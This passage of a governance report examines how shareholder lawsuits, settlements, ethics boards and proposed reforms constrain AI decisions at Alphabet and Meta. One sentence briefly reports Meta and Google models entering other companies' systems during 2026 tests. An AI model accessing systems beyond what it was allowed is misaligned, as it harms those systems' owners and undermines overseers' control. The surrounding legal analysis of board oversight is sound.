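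Now suppose the company gets every consent it needs. Its safety staff warn that the companion makes some lonely teenagers more isolated, and they recommend a six-month delay. The directors read the report, question the chief executive and vote to launch. Several teenagers come to harm and the company's shares lose half their value. Shareholders who sued the directors would almost certainly lose, even if the judge thought the decision was terrible, because the directors made an informed choice that no law forbade. The families could still sue the company for negligence.

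The result is harder to predict if the directors never asked about the companion's safety and nobody told them. That looks more like Blue Bell, except that Alphabet and Meta have hundreds of products rather than one. A shareholder would have to persuade the court that AI safety is as central to their business as clean factories are to an ice cream maker's. That becomes easier to argue as both companies add AI to more of their products.

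New laws can also make a risky decision unlawful. California now requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks, so a director who knowingly approved a release that broke one would be permitting illegal conduct, though the same decision might have been lawful two years earlier. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. If California wins, directors elsewhere will find it harder to describe weak safeguards as a business decision.

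Blycha and colleagues also argue that directors ought to know about harm from AI agents that employees use without approval. That view fits Australian law, on which they rely heavily, better than Delaware law. In Delaware, a director who should have known about a danger but didn't has usually not acted in bad faith.

The same distinction applies to the Meta and Google models that entered other companies' systems during tests in 2026. Shareholders would struggle to blame directors for the first incident unless somebody had warned the board, but after a second incident they could ask what the board had done since the first.

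### What a shareholder must do before trial

A derivative claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to pursue it. A shareholder can ask the board to sue, but directors rarely agree to sue themselves, and courts usually accept their refusal. Most shareholders instead try to show that the board is too compromised to decide.

The current test comes from the suit over Facebook's abandoned share plan that Tri-State Pension Fund lost in 2021. A judge asks three questions about each director:

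1. Did the director gain a significant personal benefit from the alleged wrongdoing?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of being liable?
3. Does the director lack independence from somebody who gained such a benefit or faces such liability?

The suit can proceed if, for each of at least half the directors, the answer to at least one question is yes. At Alphabet, that means five of ten directors. A shareholder who could disqualify Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Sundar Pichai would still need to disqualify two of the seven independent directors. At Meta, which has twelve directors, the shareholder would need to disqualify Zuckerberg and five others. Zuckerberg's power to remove the others doesn't disqualify them by itself, because Delaware judges don't assume that directors obey whoever elected them.

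In an oversight case, shareholders often rely on the second question because directors who attended the same meetings face much the same risk. But they then need detailed evidence of bad faith before they can question witnesses or demand emails.

Shareholders can get some of that evidence by inspecting company records, which Delaware allows if they have a proper purpose and some credible reason to suspect wrongdoing. Courts sometimes used to order companies to hand over emails as well as formal documents, but Delaware's March 2025 law limits most inspections to a list of formal records, including board minutes and papers given to directors. A shareholder can get other documents if the company has no minutes or similar records, or by proving a compelling need for particular ones, which is difficult.

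The 2025 inspection rules make some kinds of wrongdoing easier to hide than others. Minutes can still show that a board never discussed a risk, and gaps in the minutes helped Blue Bell's shareholders. Minutes are less likely to show that an executive overruled the safety staff. The messages saying that Zuckerberg had refused parental controls for chatbots became public because New Mexico obtained them in its own lawsuit. A shareholder using the 2025 rules would probably not have seen them.

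Delaware allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, and large companies routinely use that permission. The protection doesn't cover bad faith, which is one reason shareholders bring oversight claims despite the demanding test. Officers can't get this protection in a derivative suit. The company can pay a director's legal costs, but it generally can't reimburse damages the director owes to the company, because it would be returning the money it had just recovered, though insurance can cover those damages.

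### Two settlements

The two most important derivative settlements at these companies concerned older products, but their terms now affect how both boards oversee AI.

| | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Competition law | Privacy and Cambridge Analytica |
| First complaint | December 2021 | April 2018 |
| Progress in court | On hold from April 2022 | One day of testimony |
| Final approval | September 2025 | April 2026 |
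| Money | At least $500 million on compliance over ten years | $190 million paid to Meta |
| Source of the money | Alphabet | Directors' insurance |
| Other terms | Board risk committee and management committees | New policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers |

#### Alphabet's $500 million

Two public pension funds, one for Detroit's police and firefighters and the other for employees of Bucks County, Pennsylvania, sued Alphabet's directors and senior leaders for letting Google break competition law. Before suing, they inspected board papers about the government's investigations. Alphabet's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025) shows that the case was on hold for three years while the government's antitrust cases went ahead.

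The D&O Diary's *Alphabet Settles Antitrust-Related Derivative Suit for $500 Million* (2025) described the deal as apparently one of the largest derivative settlements ever. Alphabet promised to spend the $500 million on compliance from its own funds, rather than receiving it from anyone else. In its *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), the company acknowledged that the sum was a guaranteed minimum and not an addition to existing plans.

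Judge Rita Lin pressed the company on this point at a hearing on July 8, 2025. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025), she compared the promise to guaranteeing a teenager a $15 allowance after years of paying $20. Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, said the company could not easily calculate its past spending on compliance. He said one project to centralise compliance had cost $11 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024. The settlement requires an average of $50 million a year, which is roughly Alphabet's hourly revenue. The centralisation project alone exceeded that average in 2024.

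Feldman expected the company to spend the money in much less than ten years. Under an earlier settlement, Alphabet had promised $310 million over ten years and had nearly spent it in five. He also said the board could choose where the new money went, and most of it might go towards complying with AI regulation in Europe. Lin concluded that the deal would probably not significantly change how much Alphabet spent on compliance.

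She saw more value in the board's new Risk and Compliance Committee. The committee came from this lawsuit, not from the later shareholder proposal on AI. Feldman told Lin it was "a hundred percent this lawsuit" and he didn't think the company would otherwise have agreed to it. The shareholders' lawyer, Patrick Coughlin, said the two sides had argued about it for a year and a half.

Both lawyers had reason to exaggerate what the suit had achieved, because they wanted Lin to approve the deal and Coughlin also wanted a large fee. They told her that no other big technology company had such a committee, although Meta had given a committee responsibility for privacy and product compliance in 2024. But the documents support their account of the committee's origin. Alphabet agreed in May 2025 to create the committee, and confirmed in its written response to Lin that the committee did not yet exist.

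Other reforms are harder to credit to the shareholders. Alphabet began centralising compliance around 2022, after the suit but also during several government investigations, and Lin thought the investigations were the more likely cause. Feldman replied that if judges gave no credit for early reforms, lawyers would tell companies to delay them until they had a settlement. He was defending his client's deal, but the incentive he described is real.

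Coughlin argued that Alphabet's audit committee had concentrated on financial figures and that some problems never reached the board. Others did reach it and appeared in the minutes, but he said nothing changed. A separate committee is a sensible answer to the first complaint, but it does less about directors who hear a warning and do nothing. Lin also noted the shareholders' central allegation, that insiders had captured the board, and said it was hard to imagine a reform that would address it directly.

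Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation* reports that Lin gave the settlement final approval on September 30 but awarded the shareholders' lawyers $37 million of the $80 million they wanted. The court can still enforce the settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025). Alphabet therefore can't quietly abolish the committee while the settlement requires it, although it could if it had created the committee voluntarily.

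#### Meta's $190 million

Meta's shareholders first sued over Cambridge Analytica in April 2018. Facebook had agreed to protect users' data under a 2012 Federal Trade Commission order, and in 2019 it paid the agency a $5 billion penalty for violating it. The shareholders accused the directors of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations. They also claimed the company agreed to such a large penalty to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The order made their case much stronger than a complaint about risky data practices would have been, because it placed a specific legal obligation on the company.

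In 2023 a Delaware judge allowed the case to proceed. The trial opened on July 16, 2025, and was the first for a claim under the Caremark duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The defendants settled the next day, before Zuckerberg had to testify. He had also avoided testifying in 2017, when Facebook dropped its share plan just before trial.

The shareholders had sought at least $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026), so Meta recovered less than 3% of that. The money would come from the defendants' insurance, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*, although KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reported that Zuckerberg and the other defendants had agreed to pay. Zuckerberg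 benefits slightly, since his 13.4% stake in Meta in effect gives him about $25 million of the insurers' payment.

Derivative settlements usually release directors from further claims about the same events, so this settlement may also make it hard for shareholders to hold the directors liable for any of New Mexico's $25 billion penalty over Cambridge Analytica.

### The suits filed in November 2026

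Two new suits test whether the oversight duty covers AI training and children's safety. Both are at an early stage, and no court has assessed the allegations.

Phil Rosen, an Alphabet shareholder, filed a derivative suit against all ten directors and three other executives in federal court in California on November 11. Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* that Rosen accuses them of adopting an unlawful strategy of building AI from copyrighted works and recordings of people's voices, while calling it "responsible AI". Rosen wants damages for Alphabet, the return of executives' pay and better board oversight of copyright and biometric privacy. Alphabet had not responded in court by November 29.

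A lawsuit claiming only that AI training was risky would be weak, so Rosen alleges that the directors knowingly broke the law. That is difficult to prove for copyright. In June 2025 two federal judges sided with AI developers over training on books, though one of them ruled that a developer could not build a library of pirated copies. Directors who relied on their lawyers' view that training was legal would have a good defence, even if that view proved wrong. Rosen's claim that Google used pirated collections is a greater threat to the directors if he can show that they knew about it.

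The allegations about voices rest on a more specific rule, an Illinois law that requires companies to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a person's voiceprint. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), Rosen says Google extracted voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of speech without giving notice or getting releases. He cites Google's earlier biometric settlements, including one for $100 million, as warnings. A settlement under a privacy law is better evidence of a warning than a pending copyright suit, which may have no merit. Rosen still has to prove that Google collected voiceprints from those recordings and that the directors knew.

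Rosen also argues that Alphabet overpaid for its own shares because investors didn't know about these legal risks. The company spent $169.6 billion on 1.147 billion shares between April 2023 and November 2025, or about $148 each. Alphabet's market value in late October 2026 implies a price of roughly $300 a share, so $148 looks like a bargain. Rosen can answer that the shares would have been even cheaper if investors had known about the risks, but he would have to show by how much.

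The suit also claims that Alphabet misled shareholders in its proxy statements, the documents they read before voting. Alphabet's board used its 2025 and 2026 proxy statements to oppose shareholder proposals for a report on training data. Those proposals make it harder for any director to say that nobody had raised the subject.

Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a case against Apple's leaders that is very similar to Rosen's. A pension fund for Oklahoma police sued Alphabet's directors in September 2026 over a long series of privacy violations, including the tracking of children, according to Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026). That suit relies on penalties and settlements that Google has already paid, so the shareholders suing don't have to guess how a court will apply copyright law to AI.

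Libbey reports that a Meta shareholder sued Zuckerberg and other executives and directors on November 17 for allegedly failing to address risks involving children. Meta's settlement with the states is worth up to $18.59 billion, and the New Mexico jury found that the company had broken consumer protection law. These facts help show legal breaches and damage to the company, but they don't show what the directors knew.

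Meta's directors will probably say that they monitored the problem. Directors of the gaming platform Roblox made that argument when they asked a Delaware judge to dismiss a child safety suit, according to Law360's *Roblox Brass Seek Exit From Insider Trading, Child Safety Suit*. Meta has had a committee with written responsibility for young people's well-being since 2024, so the shareholder would find it hard to claim that the board had no monitoring system and would do better to argue that the directors ignored warnings. The committee's minutes and papers could then become the most important evidence for either side.

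If the suit covers chatbots, the messages about parental controls could support a claim against Zuckerberg as chief executive, since they suggest that safety staff's objections reached him. But the shareholder would still need to show a breach of law, and withholding parental controls was not necessarily illegal in 2024. Meta's other directors have a weaker defense for the period after August 2025, when the chatbot standards became public.

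### Do these suits make directors more careful?

The threat of paying damages does little to deter directors. Insurers paid on behalf of Meta's directors, Alphabet's settlement committed the company's money, and Delaware's courts have never ordered a director of either company to pay for an oversight failure. A director who expects to settle within the insurance limit has little to lose financially.

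In theory, insurers could provide the missing discipline by charging badly run companies more or refusing to cover them. But when the law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed insurers for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), they found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered. Even if insurers did charge more, Meta could easily afford it, and companies usually pay the premiums for their directors.

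The prospect of testimony seems to matter more. Nobody can insure Zuckerberg against answering questions under oath about what he knew, and twice his side made concessions shortly before he might have had to testify. These are only two cases, and the defendants may have had other reasons to settle. The threat also works best against wrongdoing that leaves a record. Directors who expect a lawsuit may ask more questions, or they may prefer that managers put less in writing. Coughlin suspected that technology companies had avoided dedicated committees partly because a committee that receives warnings can be blamed for ignoring them.

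Derivative suits are also slow, so they can't stop a dangerous model quickly. Meta's took seven years to reach trial, and Alphabet's took almost four to win final approval. By then, Google had released several generations of Gemini. Shareholders usually sue after a regulator, a journalist or a victim has exposed the harm, and the damages depend on what the company lost. If a Meta chatbot harmed thousands of people but cost the company nothing, shareholders would have little to recover.

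Shareholders can also sue when a company is slow to release a model. Bot Mutiny reports a proposed class action by an Alphabet investor who says executives misled the market about when Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive. The complaint is about the executives' statements, and the company could have avoided it by promising less. But executives who have announced a date now have a legal as well as a commercial reason not to delay the release for more safety tests.

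## Have ethics boards and company pledges bound management?

Google has set up ethics boards, a panel on patient data and an outside advisory council, but none is known to have stopped an AI product. It promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and withdrew the promise in 2025. Meta's Oversight Board is stronger because Meta has agreed to obey its decisions on individual posts, but the board has no known power over chatbots or model releases.

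| Body or promise | Who chose its members or wrote it | What it could decide | Who paid | Who could end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board, 2014 | Unknown | Reportedly, who controls human-level AI | Unknown | Unknown, because the contract is secret | One reported meeting |
| DeepMind Health's review panel, 2016 | DeepMind | Nothing, but it could publish criticism | DeepMind | DeepMind and its owner, Google | Closed after Google took over the health unit |
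| Google's AI Principles, 2018 | Google's management | Ruled out AI for weapons and some surveillance | – | Google's management | Ban removed in February 2025 |
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | Google | Nothing | Google | Google | Closed after nine days |
| Meta's Oversight Board, 2020 | Meta and the first members together | Whether individual posts stay up | A trust that Meta funds | Meta, by not renewing the money | Still working |

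### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, an independent London laboratory, in January 2014 for about $600 million. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. As part of the sale, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to make sure nobody abused its AI. The public learned of the board only through a leak to a technology news site, according to The Guardian. Three years later, DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever met.

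The New York Times reported in 2023 that the board had met once, in 2015, at Elon Musk's SpaceX. Time reported that the founders had also won a promise at the sale that Google would never use their technology for military or surveillance purposes.

*DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019) described a much stronger arrangement. Before the sale, the two companies signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that put an ethics board in control of any AGI DeepMind might build. One of Hodson's sources said the contract gave DeepMind solid legal backing against Google, and another said that all three founders sat on the board. Most of the 25 people interviewed were anonymous, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the contract. The board Hodson described may also not be the one that met at SpaceX.

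Even if the account is accurate, the contract may have been weaker than it sounded. Google owned all of DeepMind after the sale and could replace its directors, so it controlled both parties to the contract. Unless the founders or some outsider had a personal right to enforce it, nobody independent of Google could have sued over a breach. The contract also applied only to a technology that didn't exist yet, so the board had no authority over the AI that DeepMind was already supplying to Google's other businesses.

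### The review panel at DeepMind Health

DeepMind's other experiment with oversight was more open. In February 2016 Suleyman started a health division to build Streams, an app that would warn doctors when a patient's condition got worse. The app needed hospital records, so he appointed a panel of well-known people from British healthcare and technology to review the division's work.

One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was just for show. According to Hodson, Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it did not recall this. Julian Huppert, the panel's chair, thought the panel was more radical than Bracken had expected, because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could criticise the company openly.

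Google announced in November 2018 that it was taking over DeepMind's health division. Partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had written in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patients' data to Google's products or services. DeepMind replied that hospitals would have to agree before their contracts moved to Google, and that Google couldn't use the data for other products. Google then closed the independent panel that reviewed the division's work.

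Huppert had a point about publicity, which a director bound to secrecy can't use. But the panel had no part in the biggest decision about patients' data, which was who would own the division.

### The talks about a separate DeepMind

DeepMind's managers also spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), the options included a partial spin-out and a legal form that non-profit groups use. The founders reportedly argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching.

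Google ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

DeepMind's founders were in a weak position because they had already sold the company to Google and still needed its money. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, even though other Alphabet companies paid it £54 million for its services that year. Google could reasonably ask why it should cover such losses for years and then give up control of the results. The founders' main advantage was the loyalty of their researchers, who might have followed them elsewhere. According to The New York Times, the founders tried to break away in 2017, and Google responded by raising pay for them and their staff.

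A separate legal structure might not have protected DeepMind for long. OpenAI had one, and in November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees and Microsoft, its main investor and supplier of computing power, got him reinstated within days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls them "superstakeholders", meaning groups that aren't ordinary shareholders but have a large stake in the company's future profits and can cripple it by leaving. An independent DeepMind that relied on Google for money and computers would have been open to the same pressure.

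In April 2023, Google instead merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, to form what Google DeepMind describes as "a single, focused team". Hassabis ran the merged laboratory and gained authority over Gemini, so in one sense a founder who cared about safety became more powerful. But the laboratory also became responsible for Google's most important AI products and their deadlines.

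Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 and became chairman. The laboratory now has no chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs it day to day and reports to Sundar Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers said the change shifted power to Google's headquarters in California (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Google disputed this and said the laboratory would keep its own leadership and research autonomy, though Google can withdraw that autonomy. The 2014 ethics board seems to have played no part in these changes.

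### Google's nine-day council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outside experts to advise it on questions such as facial recognition and fairness. They were due to meet four times that year and publish a summary of their discussions. Google chose the members and had no obligation to follow their advice.

Employees quickly petitioned Google to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, from the council over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Some also objected to another member, the head of a drone company. A third member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google closed the council on April 4, before its first meeting.

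Schuett, Reuel and Carlier partly blamed the choice of members for the failure of Google's council in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). They suggest that a company appoint a separate committee to choose an ethics board's first members, because a bad start can threaten the whole board. Such a committee might have helped Google, although any council meant to represent American political opinion would probably have included somebody whom many Google employees disliked.

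The episode is poor evidence on whether advisers can restrain management, since these advisers never gave any advice. It does show how easily management can end a body that exists only because management chose to create it. Google didn't have to replace the disputed member or explain itself to a court or shareholders.

### The promise on weapons and surveillance

Google's AI Principles came out of a 2018 protest by thousands of employees against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June of that year Pichai published the principles. They listed things Google would not build, including AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

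The promise had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might have withdrawn or lost anyway.

Google removed the list on February 4, 2025, after six years and eight months. Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted international law, but it doesn't rule out any particular kind of product.

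No public record shows that Alphabet's directors voted on the change or that anyone consulted shareholders. Pichai, who is a director, presumably knew about it and may have told the rest of the board. Shareholders had no right to a vote, because the promise was a company policy and had never been part of Alphabet's charter. Some of them later cited the removal in their 2026 campaign over Google's government contracts.

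In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so the word "lawful" doesn't rule them out. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider.

Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, had tried for months to prevent such a deal and resigned in June. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he recalls asking senior people known for their concern about AI ethics to help keep DeepMind's existing commitment against "killer robots". Nearly all of them declined. He probably meant the public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons that DeepMind and its founders signed in 2018. Turner was describing a campaign he had lost, and those who declined may have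 had reasons he doesn't give. But his account suggests that nobody inside the company had the job of enforcing the pledge.

Employees got their way in 2018 but not in 2026. The later letter had far fewer signatures, and by then OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon had signed similar contracts. London staff began a union campaign in May 2026, and Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily.

Anthropic refused to drop its own restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Nolan reports that the Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. A company can keep such a promise under pressure, but it may be penalized for doing so, and later managers could still decide that the penalty is too great.

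The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have a general theory of why companies abandon promises like these, a process they call "amoral drift". Suppose a company turns down profitable but harmful work. A bidder that plans to do the work can offer shareholders a higher price for their shares. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision to sell won't change the outcome, so even those who dislike the harm accept. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore take on the harmful work before a bidder appears. Hart and Zingales suggest that founders can prevent this by keeping shares with extra votes.

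Alphabet's founders hold supervoting shares, which protect the company from a hostile takeover, so fear of one can't be why it dropped its pledge. Competition with other AI developers and the value of government contracts seem to have been reason enough.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta gave up more control than Google did, but over a narrower subject. In October 2020, Meta's Oversight Board began hearing appeals from people who disagreed with Facebook's or Instagram's decisions to remove posts or leave them up.

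Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust. The trust funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members, so Meta doesn't employ them. Meta promised $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. It pays for several years in advance, so it can't cut off the board's funding immediately after a decision it dislikes. But Meta chose the trustees, and it can let the board run out of money by not renewing the funding.

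Meta picked the first co-chairs of its Oversight Board, who helped it choose the other original members. A committee of the Oversight Board now selects new candidates, and the trustees formally appoint them. Members serve three-year terms, which the trustees can renew twice. They work part-time for six-figure pay, and the trustees can't remove them for their decisions on cases. By April 2023 the board had 22 members and an annual budget of $20 million, according to Schuett and colleagues.

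Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decision on a post unless doing so would break the law. The most famous case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook had suspended indefinitely in January 2021. The Oversight Board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook couldn't leave it open-ended. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

The Oversight Board also makes policy recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly but can refuse. Sometimes this advice matters more than the ruling. In February 2024, the board upheld Meta's decision to leave up a misleadingly edited video of President Joe Biden, but called the rule behind it incoherent. Two months later, Meta said it would label far more AI-generated content and credited the board's advice. Meta also had other reasons to act, since it was preparing for elections in many countries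 that year.

Meta can also make large changes without the Oversight Board. In January 2025 it ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later, the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure. In September 2026 Meta began testing community notes, which let users add context to posts, in 16 Latin American countries. The board's co-chairs responded with a statement (Oversight Board, 2026).

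### Does the Oversight Board have authority over AI?

The Oversight Board can rule on AI-generated posts. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake video of a British local politician because it found that the video contained hate speech against refugees.

This was one of two deepfake decisions that month. The other concerned the harassment of women, according to MediaPost's *Meta Must Do More To Protect Users From Deepfakes, Oversight Board Says* (2026). The board also asked Meta to prioritize AI content that users report. *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (Bell, 2026) quotes the board's criticism in its headline.

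No published rule gives the Oversight Board power over Meta's AI products. The board can't decide how Meta trains a model, what a chatbot may say to a teenager or when a new feature is ready. If a chatbot flirts with a child in a private conversation, there is no post to appeal about. If the child's mother puts a screenshot on Facebook and Meta removes it, the board could presumably order Meta to restore the screenshot, but it couldn't order Meta to change the chatbot.

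Meta could ask the board for advice on chatbots, since the board's rules already allow the company to request an opinion on policy. No public account suggests that Meta did so before it approved its chatbot standards.

The Oversight Board has started to study AI anyway. In July 2026 it reported that leading AI models might be restricting free expression. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, described the report as an attempt to extend the board's influence beyond Meta. In October the board announced, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), research on how companies should use language models to moderate posts. Other AI developers may find this work useful, but no contract obliges them to follow it.

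### How to design a stronger ethics board

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an AI ethics board into five questions: what it is responsible for, how it is legally structured, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it has.

The Oversight Board has a strong legal structure because it is a separate body, which can bind a company through a contract, whereas managers or directors can dissolve an internal committee whenever they like. Its funding is also more secure than that of most ethics boards. According to Schuett and colleagues, it was in practice the only ethics board that could make binding decisions. But it still relies on Meta to carry them out, because it doesn't control Facebook's computers. If Meta refused, it would breach a contract and might owe money.

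Schuett and colleagues consider the decision to release a model one of the most important points for reducing risk. They suggest that an ethics board could review each release, order an outside test and, with enough power, veto or delay the release. Google's 2019 council had neither responsibility for reviewing releases nor any binding power. DeepMind's original ethics board may have had both on paper, though only for AGI.

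Meta could in principle write a new contract that gave the Oversight Board a veto over its chatbots. The board would then need different members, because judging a cyberattack test takes different skills from judging hate speech. It would also need to work faster, since members who meet part-time can review a few dozen posts a year but would struggle to examine every model update. Mistakes would be harder to correct, because Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

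An outside board also depends on the company for information. Managers might leave out an awkward test result or bury it in a long document. Internal reviewers have better access because they know whom to ask, but they have less protection if they object. A few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, The New York Times reported that Google had created a fast track called the "Green Lane" to push its ethics reviewers to approve AI products more quickly. Google also planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. The councils in Google DeepMind's safety framework likewise have better access than an outside board but less protection.

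An outside ethics board could have both access and independence if it could communicate directly with the directors' risk committee. Alphabet didn't have such a committee when Schuett and colleagues wrote, but it does now. The directors could order managers to give the outsiders test results, and the outsiders could say publicly if the directors ignored their warnings. This would still depend on the directors caring about the warnings, which no ethics board can force them to do.

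The analysis explains what each design might achieve, but it doesn't measure whether companies with ethics boards caused less harm. Nobody could yet measure that convincingly, because there are so few boards to compare.

### Publicity and delay

An adviser without a veto can still make it harder for a company to go ahead with a bad decision. The best example is the AI ethics board at Axon, an American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. The board had eleven members and held two official meetings a year. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for every meeting they attended. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it.

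In June 2022 Axon announced plans for drones that could fire Tasers inside schools, without consulting its ethics board. Nine members of the board resigned publicly, and within days Axon paused the project. The board couldn't have ordered the pause, but by resigning, its members told customers, employees and journalists that people who knew the company well thought the plan was dangerous.

This kind of pressure works best if the advisers are respected, know about the plan in time and are free to speak. A company can weaken all three by choosing loyal advisers, telling them late and making them sign confidentiality agreements. DeepMind's secret ethics board couldn't have caused a public scandal by resigning, because the public didn't know who was on it.

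Delaying a launch can also help. If Meta had to give an outside board a month to comment before it launched an AI companion for teenagers, its safety staff would have another chance to object and reporters would have time to ask questions. No ethics board at Alphabet or Meta is known to have had that right for an AI product. The Oversight Board hears appeals after a post has appeared. Executives would see a month's delay as a serious disadvantage in a fast-moving market.

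Written promises help in a similar way, because outsiders can compare them with what a company does. When Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons, anyone could see which words it had removed, and the removal later helped start the union campaign in London.

Critics worry that ethics boards do harm by making a company look more careful than it is, a practice known as "ethics washing". Schuett and colleagues add that a company's other teams may check a product less thoroughly if they expect the ethics board to catch mistakes. Both dangers are greatest when a board has a prestigious name but little information, and smaller when it publishes its criticism, as the Oversight Board does.

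Going public once can also end an advisory board's influence. After the resignations, Axon's old board effectively ceased to exist. Later that year the company created a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

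## Which reforms have been proposed, and would they work?

Google's advisory council and its promise on weapons ended when management no longer wanted them. Most proposed reforms are meant to avoid this by giving authority to people managers can't easily dismiss, such as outside shareholders, auditors, trustees or state officials. But Alphabet and Meta would have to adopt most of these reforms themselves, and their founders can usually refuse.

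| Reform | Who could adopt it | Could a founder block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The board and a majority of votes | Yes |
| Separate vote of outside shareholders | The board, a stock exchange or lawmakers | Only if the company has a choice |
| Vote results by share class | The board | Only through the directors |
| Internal audit of AI | The board | Only through the directors |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | Management | Yes |
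| Public register of decisions | Management | Yes |
| Pay tied to safety | The board | Only through the directors |
| Control by a trust or foundation | The board and a majority of votes | Yes |
| State AI laws | State legislatures | No |

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause is a charter term that ends extra voting rights after a set time or event. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, asked the two main American stock exchanges to require newly listed companies to end any extra voting rights within seven years unless shareholders chose to extend them. Neither exchange adopted the rule, which would not have covered companies already listed. If Google and Facebook had gone public with seven-year clauses, their founders' extra votes would have ended in 2011 and 2019 unless shareholders had extended them.

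The case for a time limit rests mainly on studies of how investors value dual-class companies as they age. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared American dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2015 with similar single-class companies. The dual-class companies began with higher valuations on average, but the advantage disappeared six to nine years after listing. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found that as dual-class companies aged, their profit margins and innovation also weakened relative to those of other companies.

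In a 2018 speech, Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, presented a study of 157 companies that had listed with dual-class shares over the previous 15 years. A little under half had a sunset clause. Seven or more years after listing, the companies with permanent extra votes traded at a significant discount to those with a clause. The clause may not have caused the difference, because founders who accept a time limit may also run their companies differently.

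Other studies have found mixed results. Scott Smart, Ramabhadran Thirumalai and Chad Zutter found that dual-class companies that listed in the 1990s had lower valuations from the start. Valentin Dimitrov and Prem Jain studied 178 companies that switched from one class of shares to two between 1979 and 1998. These companies' shares beat the benchmark by about 23% over the next four years, so giving insiders more votes did not generally hurt investors. Averages are also a poor guide to exceptional companies such as Meta, which was worth about $104 billion when it listed as Facebook and about $1.7 trillion in October 2026.

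All of this research measures value to shareholders, not safety. A company can be worth more because it ignores harm to other people, and none of these studies tested whether companies with sunset clauses release fewer dangerous products.

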